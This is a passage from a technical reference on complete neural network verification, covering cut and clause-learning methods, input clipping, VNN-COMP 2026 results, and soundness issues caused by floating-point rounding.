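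| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.0% (5.6 s) | 46.0% (38 s) | 48.5% (5.7 s) | 49.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 41.5% (50 s) | 35.0% (140 s) | 47.5% (29 s) | 53.0% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 50.5% (5.9 s) | 49.0% (71 s) | 55.5% (12 s) | 57.5% |

MN-BaB's results here are the opposite of those on the residual networks, where it beat or matched β-CROWN. Its developers argue that tighter bounds help most on large, lightly regularised networks, which have so many unstable neurons that splitting one changes little. That fits the residual networks, but the evidence is a difference of a few images out of 100 on each.

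α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition, still uses cuts through GCP-CROWN and a later method, BICCOS, which infers them from the search tree. It also uses integer programming directly for smaller networks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### Joint constraints for two or three neurons

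Another way to limit the cost is to compute joint constraints for only a few neurons. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, do this in Marabou, before the search begins:

1. Compute bounds for every neuron with DeepPoly.
2. Score the unstable neurons with a formula adapted from a splitting rule. Choose the layer with the highest total, and its two or three highest-scoring neurons.
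3. Form sums of the terms g − s·h for these neurons, where s is the slope of one of the neuron's lines. Each term has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, and at least two are non-zero.
4. Find an upper limit for each sum. To tighten it, compute a limit for every combination of active and inactive states, and keep the largest.
5. Solve LPs with the new constraints to tighten the bounds across the network. Repeat up to ten times.

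The fourth step can find the cut for the small network. With slopes of zero, one of the sums is g₂ − g₁. Its maximum is −0.5 when both neurons are active, and 0 when only h₁ is active or neither is. No allowed input activates only h₂. The largest of these maxima is 0, so g₂ ≤ g₁.

Shmuel and Katz link at most three neurons because the number of coefficient choices grows from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. After this initial tightening, Marabou searches with DeepPoly alone, so it does not repeat the extra work in every sub-domain.

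The tests covered 344 robustness properties of digit classifiers, with a time limit of 14,100 seconds. Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly alone, 301 with constraints for a few neurons, and 94 with constraints for nearly all neurons. Of the 99 additional properties, 65 came from a single network with eight layers of 100 neurons. But on a network with multiplication and softmax layers, Marabou solved all 36 properties with constraints for nearly all neurons, averaging 6,485 seconds, and 29 with constraints for a few, averaging 54 seconds. DeepPoly alone was fastest on many easy properties.

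These tests used dual-core machines without GPUs and did not include β-CROWN or PRIMA. They show that adding a few joint constraints helps Marabou, but not whether doing so would help a verifier that can already bound hundreds of sub-domains at once.

### Input regions that are balls

The shape of the input region can also link neurons. A robustness property can limit the total change to the input rather than the change to each pixel, so that x lies in a ball of Euclidean radius ρ around x₀ instead of a box. Bound propagation can minimise its final linear function exactly over the ball, but it sets the lines for the ReLUs as if the region were the surrounding box. With n inputs, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

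Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, remove this error with an idea from semidefinite programming. That method normally keeps a matrix of products between neurons, with n² entries for a layer of n neurons, and its running time grows roughly with n³. SDP-CROWN needs only one additional parameter per layer, λ ≥ 0. It keeps the slopes from bound propagation and replaces the constant with one that is valid on the ball. For a ball centred at zero and a weighted sum of ReLUs with weights c and slopes a, the constant is

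−½·(λρ² + ‖φ‖²/λ), where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − aᵢ, aᵢ, 0)

and ‖φ‖ is the Euclidean length of φ. The best λ is ‖φ‖/ρ, which gives −ρ‖φ‖.

An example is f = −ReLU(x₁) − … − ReLU(x₁₀₀) on a ball of radius ρ around zero. For each neuron, the box line has slope −½ and constant −½ρ, so the constants add up to −50ρ. Minimising the linear part over the ball subtracts another 5ρ, which gives a bound of −55ρ. The new constant is −5ρ, which raises the bound to −10ρ, the true minimum. The constant shrinks by a factor of 10, which is √n for n = 100 neurons. Chiu and colleagues prove that √n is the largest possible improvement for a ball centred at zero.

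On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN proved robustness for 63.5% of images, taking 73 seconds per image, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN, 5.0% for β-CROWN and 6.0% for BICCOS. A crude method that multiplies together limits on how much each layer can stretch a change in its input reached 47.5% in almost no time, so much of the gap comes from applying linear bounds designed for boxes to a ball-shaped region. SDP-CROWN offers no such gain on the box-shaped regions in the rest of this reference, because its advantage depends on the region being a ball.

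## Using one sub-domain's conflict to rule out others

When a linear program or a growing multiplier exposes a conflict, the verifier discards the sub-domain without recording the reason, so the same conflict can recur. If the search splits ten other neurons before it reaches two conflicting ones, those two can occur together in as many as 1,024 branches, and the verifier has to find the conflict in each. Several verifiers now record such conflicts as logical clauses or cuts. A third method, clipping, keeps no record but reduces the computation needed to find many conflicts enough that the verifier can find them again each time.

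### Clauses and cuts

In the small network, x runs from −1 to 1, h₁ = x and h₂ = x − 0.5. No input makes h₁ inactive and h₂ active. As a logical clause, this reads

(h₁ is active) or (h₂ is inactive).

The same fact can be written as the inequality z₂ ≤ z₁, where zᵢ is 1 if neuron hᵢ is active and 0 if it is inactive. Both forms let the verifier fix a neuron's sign without splitting on it. If h₂ is active, h₁ must be active too, and if h₁ is inactive, h₂ must also be inactive.

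The general rule is just as short. Suppose the verifier has closed a sub-domain in which the neurons in a set P are active and those in a set M are inactive. The clause requires at least one of these neurons to have the opposite sign, and the inequality is

Σ z over P − Σ z over M ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. With P = {2} and M = {1}, this gives z₂ − z₁ ≤ 0.

A verifier can close a sub-domain that isn't empty, because it also closes a sub-domain when its lower bound reaches zero. The clause then rules out counterexamples with those signs, but other inputs may still have them. For example, the leaf where both neurons are active has a lower bound of 0.5, so it yields z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, even though both neurons are active for every x from 0.5 to 1.

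The cuts that GCP-CROWN takes from an integer-programming solver hold at every input in the box, but this cut removes some of those inputs. A proof can still use it because f is non-negative at every input it removes. However, the resulting bound can exceed the true minimum of f over the box. If the verifier closes the other three leaves first and adds their cuts, the bound on what remains can rise to 0.5, while the minimum over the box is 0.

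A valid cut may also leave the bound unchanged. Adding z₂ ≤ z₁ to the linear program for the whole box leaves its minimum at −0.25, because that minimum occurs at x = 0 with z₂ = 0.5, and setting z₁ to 1 there satisfies the cut. The cut takes effect only after a split on h₁. On the inactive side, z₁ is 0, so the cut forces z₂ to 0 and raises the bound to 0, and h₂ needs no split there.

### A full list of splits teaches its own tree nothing

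Turning every closed sub-domain into a clause and applying those clauses to the rest of the search achieves nothing, as Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. Every open sub-domain in the tree has the opposite sign from a given closed one at some split, so it already satisfies that closed sub-domain's clause.

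On the small network, the search that splits h₁ first derives the cut z₂ ≤ z₁ from the leaf where h₁ is inactive and h₂ is active. In every sub-domain where h₁ is active, z₁ = 1, so the cut reduces to z₂ ≤ 1 and rules out nothing.

A clause becomes useful if the verifier reuses it in a search that splits neurons in another order, or in another query about the same network. It also becomes useful if the verifier can shorten it. In the opening example, the full list names twelve neurons and rules out one branch, whereas a clause naming only the two conflicting neurons rules out all 1,024.

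### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

Satisfiability solvers have long used *conflict-driven clause learning* to shorten clauses in this way. The solver sets one variable at a time to true or false. After each choice, it looks for clauses in which all but one condition is false, since the last condition must then be true. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces which choices led to it, stores a clause that names only those choices, and returns to the earliest point where the new clause forces a value.

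Ehlers' Planet already used a satisfiability solver to choose the signs of neurons. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, builds its whole search on this technique. According to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), NeuralSAT follows DPLL(T), the framework of general-purpose solvers such as Z3. A satisfiability solver proposes signs, and a second component, the theory solver, over-approximates the network to test whether they are feasible. NeuralSAT uses Gurobi for linear programs.

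The benefit of such a design depends on the theory solver's explanation. If bound propagation proves a sub-domain with twelve splits and reports all twelve as the reason, the learned clause is as long as the path and has the weakness described above.

NeuralSAT came second of seven ranked tools in the 2025 competition and, according to Ladner and colleagues, fourth of thirteen in 2026. Its developers stress that it needs no tuning for each benchmark. The rankings compare whole programs, so they do not show how much clause learning contributed.

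### Carrying conflicts into the next query

Many tasks call a verifier repeatedly on one network. To find the largest ε for which an image is robust, for example, a program tries one value, then a larger or smaller one depending on the answer. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) stores the conflicts from each query and reuses them in later ones.

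A conflict stays valid in a changed query if

- the network is the same,
- the new input region lies inside the old one, and
- every output that counts as a violation in the new query also counted as one in the old query.

Any counterexample to the new query is then also a counterexample to the old one, and solving the old query has already ruled out those signs. Elsaleh and colleagues call the new query a refinement of the old one.

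Reusing a conflict when a condition fails can hide a counterexample. In the small network with the property f ≥ 0, the verifier closes the leaf with h₁ active and h₂ inactive, where f equals x. Strengthening the property to f ≥ 0.2 makes x = 0.1 a counterexample in that leaf, but the old conflict would still rule it out. Widening the input region is just as dangerous, because the new part may contain inputs with the excluded signs.

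The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The conflict "h₁ inactive, h₂ active" still holds after the change to f ≥ 0.2, because that leaf contains no inputs. A verifier could reuse more conflicts if it recorded whether each closed sub-domain was empty or contained inputs but was proved free of violations. This would matter for image classifiers, where the query for each wrong class has its own set of violations and these queries need not be refinements of one another.

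The implementation adds a satisfiability solver, CaDiCaL, to Marabou. At each node of the search:

1. Marabou runs its usual bound propagation.
2. It passes the signs fixed so far to CaDiCaL, which already holds the inherited clauses.
3. If these signs contradict the clauses, Marabou closes the sub-domain.
4. Otherwise CaDiCaL returns any further signs that the clauses force, and Marabou adds them as constraints.

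The solver can also combine clauses, so even full-length clauses can be useful in a new search. Suppose an earlier query closed both leaves below "h₁ inactive", producing the clauses "h₁ is active or h₂ is inactive" and "h₁ is active or h₂ is active". Together they imply that h₁ is active, so the next query can drop the whole inactive side without splitting it.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on two tasks with a clear measure of time. The table gives averages per task.

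| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts stored | Times a conflict took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius, digit network | 315.6 s (160 solved) | 233.5 s (185 solved) | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting, spacecraft docking | 84.1 s (489 solved) | 43.9 s (491 solved) | 7.9 | 1.7 |

The radius search covered 1,000 images, so most remained unsolved either way. The structure of the search also limits reuse, because once the verifier proves a radius safe, every later radius is larger and the conflicts from that proof no longer apply. The search can reuse conflicts only from queries that found a counterexample or timed out, and those queries had explored only part of their tree.

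Input splitting suits the method better. When a query times out, the program halves the widest input range and tries each half, so each new query is always a refinement of the one that timed out. The queries came from training a network that certifies the safety of a docking manoeuvre. The comparison excludes 189 of the original 680 queries because they needed no input split. Time fell by nearly half, with fewer than two uses of a conflict per task. A conflict that closes a sub-domain near the root can save a great deal of work, but Elsaleh and colleagues don't break down the saving.

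Conflict reuse hardly changed the result on a third task, finding a small set of pixels that determines a traffic-sign classifier's answer. The average set shrank from 848.5 pixels to 844.2, and only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse.

### BICCOS: cuts from proved sub-domains

BICCOS, introduced by Zhou, Brix and colleagues, works inside a single query on a GPU. It turns closed sub-domains into cuts, which are inequalities on the variables z, and adds them to GCP-CROWN's bound propagation, which handles cuts through multipliers.

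This required a change to GCP-CROWN. Its formula treated each z in a cut as free between 0 and 1, but splits fix some of them, and they fix different ones in each sub-domain. Rewriting every cut for every sub-domain would be slow, so BICCOS keeps one list of cuts for all sub-domains and adjusts the backward pass. If a split has made a neuron active, its z equals 1 and its term in the cut becomes a constant, and if a split has made it inactive, the term vanishes.

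Most of the method concerns shortening. For a closed sub-domain, BICCOS

1. scores each split by how much the lower bound rose when the search added it,
2. keeps every split whose multiplier is positive, since that constraint contributes to the current bound,
3. drops a set percentage of the remaining splits, those with the lowest scores,
4. bounds the larger sub-domain that the shorter list describes.

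If the new bound is still zero or more, the shorter list gives a valid cut, and BICCOS repeats the shortening until the proof fails. The check in the last step matters because a zero multiplier shows only that the constraint adds nothing to this particular bound.

Suppose the search on the small network has split h₁ first and then closed the leaf where both neurons are active. The split on h₁ left the bound at −0.25, so it scores 0. The split on h₂ raised the bound to 0.5, with both multipliers at zero, so it scores 0.75. BICCOS drops h₁ and bounds the sub-domain where only h₂ has to be active. With slope 1 for h₁, the bound is again 0.5, so the cut z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 becomes z₂ ≤ 0.

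Unlike the original, the shorter cut applies on the other side of the first split, where it removes the leaf with h₂ active and raises the bound to 0. It would also raise the bound for the whole box from −0.25 to 0. This amounts to having split h₂ first, so the cut makes up for the poor choice at the root.

With N unstable neurons, a cut from a list of k splits excludes 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ of the 2ᴺ sign combinations, so each split dropped from the list doubles the number excluded. Zhou and colleagues also prove that a cut from a shorter list implies the cut from any longer list that contains all its splits, even when the z take fractional values. BICCOS merges cuts where it can. For instance, it merges z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 and z₁ ≤ z₂ into z₁ = 0.

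The additional check requires a bounding pass, so shortening the conflict reduces the total only if it saves more than one pass elsewhere. If the search handles the active side of h₁ first, it computes five bounds by the time it has closed that side's leaf, one more for the check, and one to bound the inactive side with the new cut. The total is seven, the same as for the search without cuts. In a larger tree, the same cut would be useful in many sub-domains.

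Two further changes help produce short lists. BICCOS explores sub-domains nearest the root first, because they have the fewest splits. Before the main search, it also grows several shallow trees side by side, each starting with different splits. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others and may not already hold there, so it can help even if it hasn't been shortened. After a short time, BICCOS keeps only the tree it has expanded most often, along with the cuts from all the trees.

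The table shows how many properties each method proved on competition benchmarks. The upper bound is the number that might still be true.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with solver cuts | BICCOS | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

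On the small networks of oval22, cuts from an integer-programming solver do nearly as well. They add nothing on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, some with over 30 million parameters, because the solver may return no cuts before time runs out. BICCOS, which needs no such solver, proves two more properties than β-CROWN on the 2022 set and five or six more on each of the 2024 sets, although the gains were only two or three in a later rerun of the 2024 sets on newer hardware, described below.

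### Clip-and-Verify: shrinking the box

A verifier can use cuts and clauses only after it has found a conflict. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each sub-domain's own constraints to remove inputs that the sub-domain cannot contain.

In the small network, the split "h₁ inactive" means x ≤ 0, which shrinks the input range from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0]. Then h₂ = x − 0.5 is at most −0.5, so arithmetic alone shows that h₂ is inactive and f is 0. If the search has also made h₂ active, x must be at least 0.5. The lower limit on x then exceeds the upper limit, so the sub-domain is empty.

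On the other side of the split, clipping x to the range from 0 to 1 raises the bound on f to 0, so one split on the unfavourable neuron proves the property. Clipping reaches the same result as β-CROWN, which recomputes the hidden-layer bounds with multipliers, but avoids the computation that rules out that method in large networks.

A neuron in a deeper hidden layer is not a linear function of the network input x, so the verifier uses the relaxation to turn the neuron's split constraint into a linear constraint on x. Bound propagation gives linear upper and lower bounds, in terms of x, on the neuron's input h. If a split requires h ≥ 0, the upper bound must be at least zero. If it requires h ≤ 0, the lower bound must be at most zero. The verifier already has both bounds from the first bounding pass.

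**Relaxed clipping** shrinks the box. For a constraint a·x + c ≤ 0 and an input xᵢ with aᵢ > 0, it sets every other input to the end of its range that leaves xᵢ the most room, which gives

xᵢ ≤ −(c + Σ min aⱼxⱼ)/aᵢ, summed over all j ≠ i.

If aᵢ is negative, the same expression is a lower limit. These limits give the smallest box that contains every input allowed by that one constraint, and the time to compute them is proportional to the number of input dimensions. The verifier then minimises its stored lines for all hidden neurons over the new box, without another backward pass. On a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this can take 0.3 seconds per sub-domain, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing the lines.

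**Complete clipping** tightens the bounds of individual neurons using the constraint itself instead of a box around it. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with inputs x₁ from −1 to 2 and x₂ from −2 to 1, and

h₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, h₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, f = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂).

On the side where h₁ ≤ 0, h₂ − βh₁ is at least h₂ for any β ≥ 0, so its maximum over the box is an upper bound on h₂. This maximum is piecewise linear in β, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of an input crosses zero, here at β = 1/7 and β = 5. It is 5 at β = 0, about 1.86 at β = 1/7 and −3 at β = 5, and then it rises. The best bound is therefore −3, so h₂ is inactive on this side.

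In general, the method sorts these crossing points and finds the one where the slope changes sign, so it can solve the single-constraint case exactly without gradient steps. This takes on the order of n·log n operations for n inputs. With several constraints, the method optimises one multiplier at a time and may not find the best combination.

Relaxed clipping gives about −2.71 for the same bound, which also shows that h₂ is inactive. Zhou and colleagues, however, report a bound of −2 on f for relaxed clipping and count only complete clipping as a proof. They get this result because, for the illustration, they fix the slope for h₁ at 1 and ignore that the split has already set ReLU(h₁) to zero. If they used that fact, relaxed clipping would prove the property on this side too.

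### Clipping with a partial proof

A bound that fails to verify a whole sub-domain may still prove the property on part of it. With CROWN's default slope of 1, the small network has f ≥ 0.75x − 0.25, whose minimum over the box is −1. But this bound is non-negative for every x ≥ 1/3, so any counterexample must have x between −1 and 1/3. Clipping x to this range makes h₂ at most −1/6 and therefore inactive. A second bounding pass then gives f ≥ 0, which completes the proof without a split.

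The slope that gives the best overall bound can be the least useful for clipping. The optimised slope of 0.25 gives a much better bound of −0.25, but its line is constant and doesn't prove the property at any input, so it can't clip anything.

Zhou and colleagues use this mainly when the search splits the input box. They clip after each split rather than before, so each half can apply its parent's line to its own smaller range.

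The table gives sub-domain counts and total times for three benchmarks with input splitting. LSNC concerns neural controllers with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must keep falling for the system to be stable. The relaxed version includes clipping after the split.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million (115 s) | 66.4 million (98 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
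| Aircraft networks | 7.2 million (281 s) | 2.6 million (150 s) | 1.5 million (169 s) |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million (1,581 s) | 2.3 million (1,166 s) | 2.1 million (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping always leaves the fewest sub-domains, but the total time does not fall in proportion. On LSNC, it removed 96% of the sub-domains but cut the time by only 27%, because each remaining sub-domain took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it nearly doubled the total time.

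The saving on the aircraft networks comes almost entirely from one property. α,β-CROWN averaged 1.03 seconds on the easy properties and took 19.2 seconds on a hard one, or about 160 seconds for the 138 it proved. Its overall time of 281 seconds therefore seems to include a 120-second timeout on the one property it failed to prove. Clipping proved that property in 7 to 9 seconds and made almost no difference on the easy ones.

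Clipping helps more on harder control problems. Within a three-day limit, α,β-CROWN without clipping failed to verify a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor. With relaxed clipping, it took about 58 hours, and with complete clipping, about 22. For a version with a larger region of starting states, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

When the search splits neurons, Zhou and colleagues apply complete clipping only to the neurons with the highest BaBSR-style scores. On one CIFAR-10 network, tightening 20 neurons per layer raised the number of proved properties from 84 to 86 in about the same average time. Tightening every neuron cut the number of sub-domains from 6,109 to 1,882, but it doubled the time, and one of those 86 properties timed out.

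### Cost, blind spots and batches

The methods differ in what they add to each sub-domain, which conflicts they miss, and how well they suit a GPU that bounds hundreds of sub-domains at once.

| | Clause learning | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional work | a satisfiability check per sub-domain | a multiplier per cut, and a new bound for each attempt to shorten | simple sums, or a sort for each neuron and constraint |
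| Conflicts it misses | those that no stored clauses imply | those whose cuts stay too long to matter elsewhere | those that need several constraints at once, or that the relaxation hides |
| Fit with batches | separate checks, on a CPU in Marabou | cuts shared by the whole batch | same steps for every sub-domain |

Clipping can miss a conflict between two constraints when each can be satisfied on its own. Suppose x and y range from −1 to 1, one split requires x − y ≥ 0.1, and another requires y − x ≥ 0.1. Adding the constraints gives 0 ≥ 0.2, so the sub-domain is empty. But relaxed clipping applies each constraint separately, which trims only 0.1 from one end of each range and leaves both x and y between −0.9 and 0.9. Repeated passes would eventually expose the conflict, but the version that treats all constraints in parallel makes only one pass. Solving a linear program with both constraints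 would reveal the conflict immediately, and a stored clause would exclude that pair of splits in every later sub-domain.

Clipping can also miss conflicts at a leaf because the verifier computes the lines for deeper neurons at the start of the search, when many earlier ReLUs are still relaxed, and does not recompute them after each split. The linear program at a leaf has no relaxed ReLUs, so it can find conflicts that clipping misses. Clipping therefore speeds up the search, but completeness still depends on this final check.

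Clipping's advantage is its speed on a GPU. Zhou and colleagues replaced complete clipping with Gurobi on the hard aircraft property. Limited to ten simplex steps, Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, compared with 0.0028 seconds for clipping, and the two had similar average errors. PDLP, a solver that can run on GPUs, was no faster than Gurobi, and when limited to 20 steps it returned no usable bound in 38% of cases. PDLP is designed for one very large linear program, whereas a verifier has millions of small ones.

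Nobody in these studies compares all three approaches on the same machine, but the clipping experiments include BICCOS. These are the numbers of properties proved:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | with BICCOS | with clipping | with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 |

Cuts help more on the small networks, and clipping helps more on the large ones. The gains are roughly additive, which suggests that the two methods find different conflicts. On CIFAR-100, clipping reduced the average number of sub-domains per proved property from 1,536 to 153, although the average time fell only from 8.2 to 6.6 seconds.

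## What the completeness guarantee amounts to in practice

A complete verifier decides every property if it has enough time. In the field's 2026 annual competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, usually had a few minutes or less per property, and it left 208 of 3,373 undecided. Limits on time, memory and gradient steps can only leave a property undecided. Rounding errors and bugs are more serious because they can make the answer wrong, and the completeness theorems assume that neither occurs.

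### Rules, hardware and scoring

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks. Their limits averaged 141 seconds and ranged from 20 seconds for small text classifiers to about 20 minutes for an image network with 138 million parameters.

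Ladner and colleagues, who organised the competition, ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each team could choose a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, or one of two machines with fewer cores and a GPU. Ten of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, ran on an A10G card with 24 GB of memory.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for an undecided instance, and loses 150 for an incorrect result, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. Speed doesn't affect the score as long as the answer arrives within the time limit. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

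Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. They therefore penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is already known.

### The 2026 results

The table shows the four highest-ranked tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits.

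| Tool | Proved | Disproved | Share solved | Undecided | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 208 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 265 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 694 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 642 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 1,808 | 14 |

"Undecided" here includes crashes and networks that a tool could not read. SuperSimple trails the leading tools mostly in proofs. Its simple attack found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN did, but SuperSimple produced only 27% as many proofs.

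α,β-CROWN solved every instance on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and seven benchmarks account for nearly all of the instances it left open:

| Benchmark | Instances | Average time limit | Undecided, α,β-CROWN | Undecided, Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 100 s | 77 | 89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 40 | 42 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 30 s | 28 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 s | 23 | 22 |
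| Challenging certified training | 60 | 360 s | 22 | 27 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | 9 | 23 |
| YOLO object detection | 72 | 300 s | 6 | 8 |
| All 17 others | 2,416 | – | 3 | 26 |

Network size does not explain the pattern. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million parameters, although some of those properties let only one pixel vary. The CORA networks have seven layers of 250 neurons, but their proposers set a short time limit to encourage fast verification.

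The 93.8% figure depends on which properties the proposers submitted, so it also does not estimate how often a verifier succeeds on properties in general. The text-classification benchmark supplies almost a third of all instances, on networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without that benchmark, the share it solved falls to 90.9%. However, the proposers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed the properties that CROWN alone could prove, which made those benchmarks harder.

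According to Kaulen and colleagues, the 2025 edition used the same scoring and the same choice of machines, but had only 16 regular benchmarks and seven ranked tools. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Because the benchmarks changed, a difference in the share solved would not measure progress. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of benchmarks to measure it.

### What a time limit leaves open

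The proposer of the certified-training benchmark ran a larger test while preparing it. He trained six image classifiers with methods that make robustness easier to prove, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5.0%) timed out.

The share of images that timed out was highest, at 14.3%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255. This network classifies 85.4% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 60.3%. The true share of robust images is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%. Of the correctly classified images that α,β-CROWN could not certify, more ended in a timeout than in a counterexample.

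Splitting every branch once more doubles the number of sub-domains, so raising the time limit from 100 to 1,000 seconds allows only slightly more than three extra splits per branch.

Memory is a weaker obstacle in theory. A search that always continues with the newest sub-domain has to store at most one sibling per level, or 3,172 for the Base network. GPU verifiers store many more because they need hundreds of sub-domains for each batch and often choose them by their bounds. Xu and colleagues' threshold of 12,000 does not affect completeness if reaching it only triggers linear programs, but a verifier that gives up at its cap is no longer complete. The search in NeVer2, another verifier, is complete as its developers describe it in the 2024 competition report, but they note that a timeout or a maximum depth makes it incomplete.

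Wang and colleagues' completeness proof assumes a line search that makes the gradient steps converge. A verifier that stops after 20 steps is not guaranteed to converge, so it can leave a leaf undecided even if it has hours left to run, unless it also solves a linear program there.

### When rounding turns a sound bound into a false one

The proofs in earlier sections use real numbers, whereas computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent 16,777,217, which is 2²⁴ + 1, and rounds it to 16,777,216. Suppose that the last step of bound propagation has to add

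−16,777,216 − 1 + 16,777,216.

The exact result is −1, which does not justify discarding the sub-domain. In 32-bit arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, the sum of the first two terms rounds to −16,777,216 and the total is 0, so the verifier discards the sub-domain anyway.

Ordinary networks rarely contain such large constants, but an attacker can add them to deceive a verifier. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues used them to build networks whose real robustness differed radically from the value that a complete verifier computed, and to hide a backdoor from the verifier. Very small changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected that others were possible. Jia and Rinard showed that the problem also affects normally trained networks. They found inputs to one such network that violate a complete verifier's robustness claims.

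In an ordinary network, rounding errors matter when the bound is close to zero. For a sum of n products aᵢxᵢ, the error is at most about

n · 2⁻²⁴ · Σ|aᵢxᵢ|

in 32-bit arithmetic. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor in front of the sum is about 0.00018. If the absolute values add up to 10, a computed bound of 0.001 could therefore belong to a true value below zero. Errors of opposite sign usually cancel and leave much less than this worst case, but a proof cannot rely on that. In 64-bit arithmetic, the factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

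A linear-programming solver also rounds and accepts small violations of its constraints. A wrong answer of "infeasible" is especially serious because the verifier then discards the whole sub-domain. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report a related failure in Marabou. On the vision transformers, Marabou's competition version passed the problem to Gurobi, which could return "infeasible" where a counterexample should exist. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the error. Marabou's developers had not found the cause by the time of the report, so it may not have been rounding.

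### Which network does the proof describe?

Running the network also introduces rounding error, so a proof in exact arithmetic describes a mathematical function that computers only approximate. The computed output for a given input can depend on the software, the processor and the order of the additions. When the output is near zero, one program may compute a violation where another does not.

Earlier competitions handled this by allowing counterexamples to violate the constraints slightly. But a property can hold on the original box and fail on a slightly larger one, so one tool could prove the property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct.

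For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the specified region, and they ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, neither the tool that submitted the counterexample nor a tool that reported a proof is penalized.

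The new rule still allows tools to contradict each other, and the results appear to contain one such case. On the extended track's adaptive cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 instances, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each returned 17 counterexamples. At least one property must therefore have both a proof and a counterexample, yet no tool lost points. A counterexample within the tolerance would explain this.

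### Benchmarks with known answers

A false proof is exposed only when someone finds a counterexample, so some benchmarks include planted ones. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, has 60 instances on a feedforward network and a residual network. It uses only common operations so that most tools can run it. Some of its properties have hidden counterexamples meant to escape projected gradient descent, the usual attack, so any verifier that claims to have proved one of these properties must be wrong.

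| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple found none of the hidden counterexamples, of which there were at least 45, so hiding them worked against the simplest attack. α,β-CROWN found the most, but its developers also built the benchmark. A single penalty reduced α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark from 590 to 440 points. As a result, Vibecheck won the benchmark despite giving six fewer correct answers.

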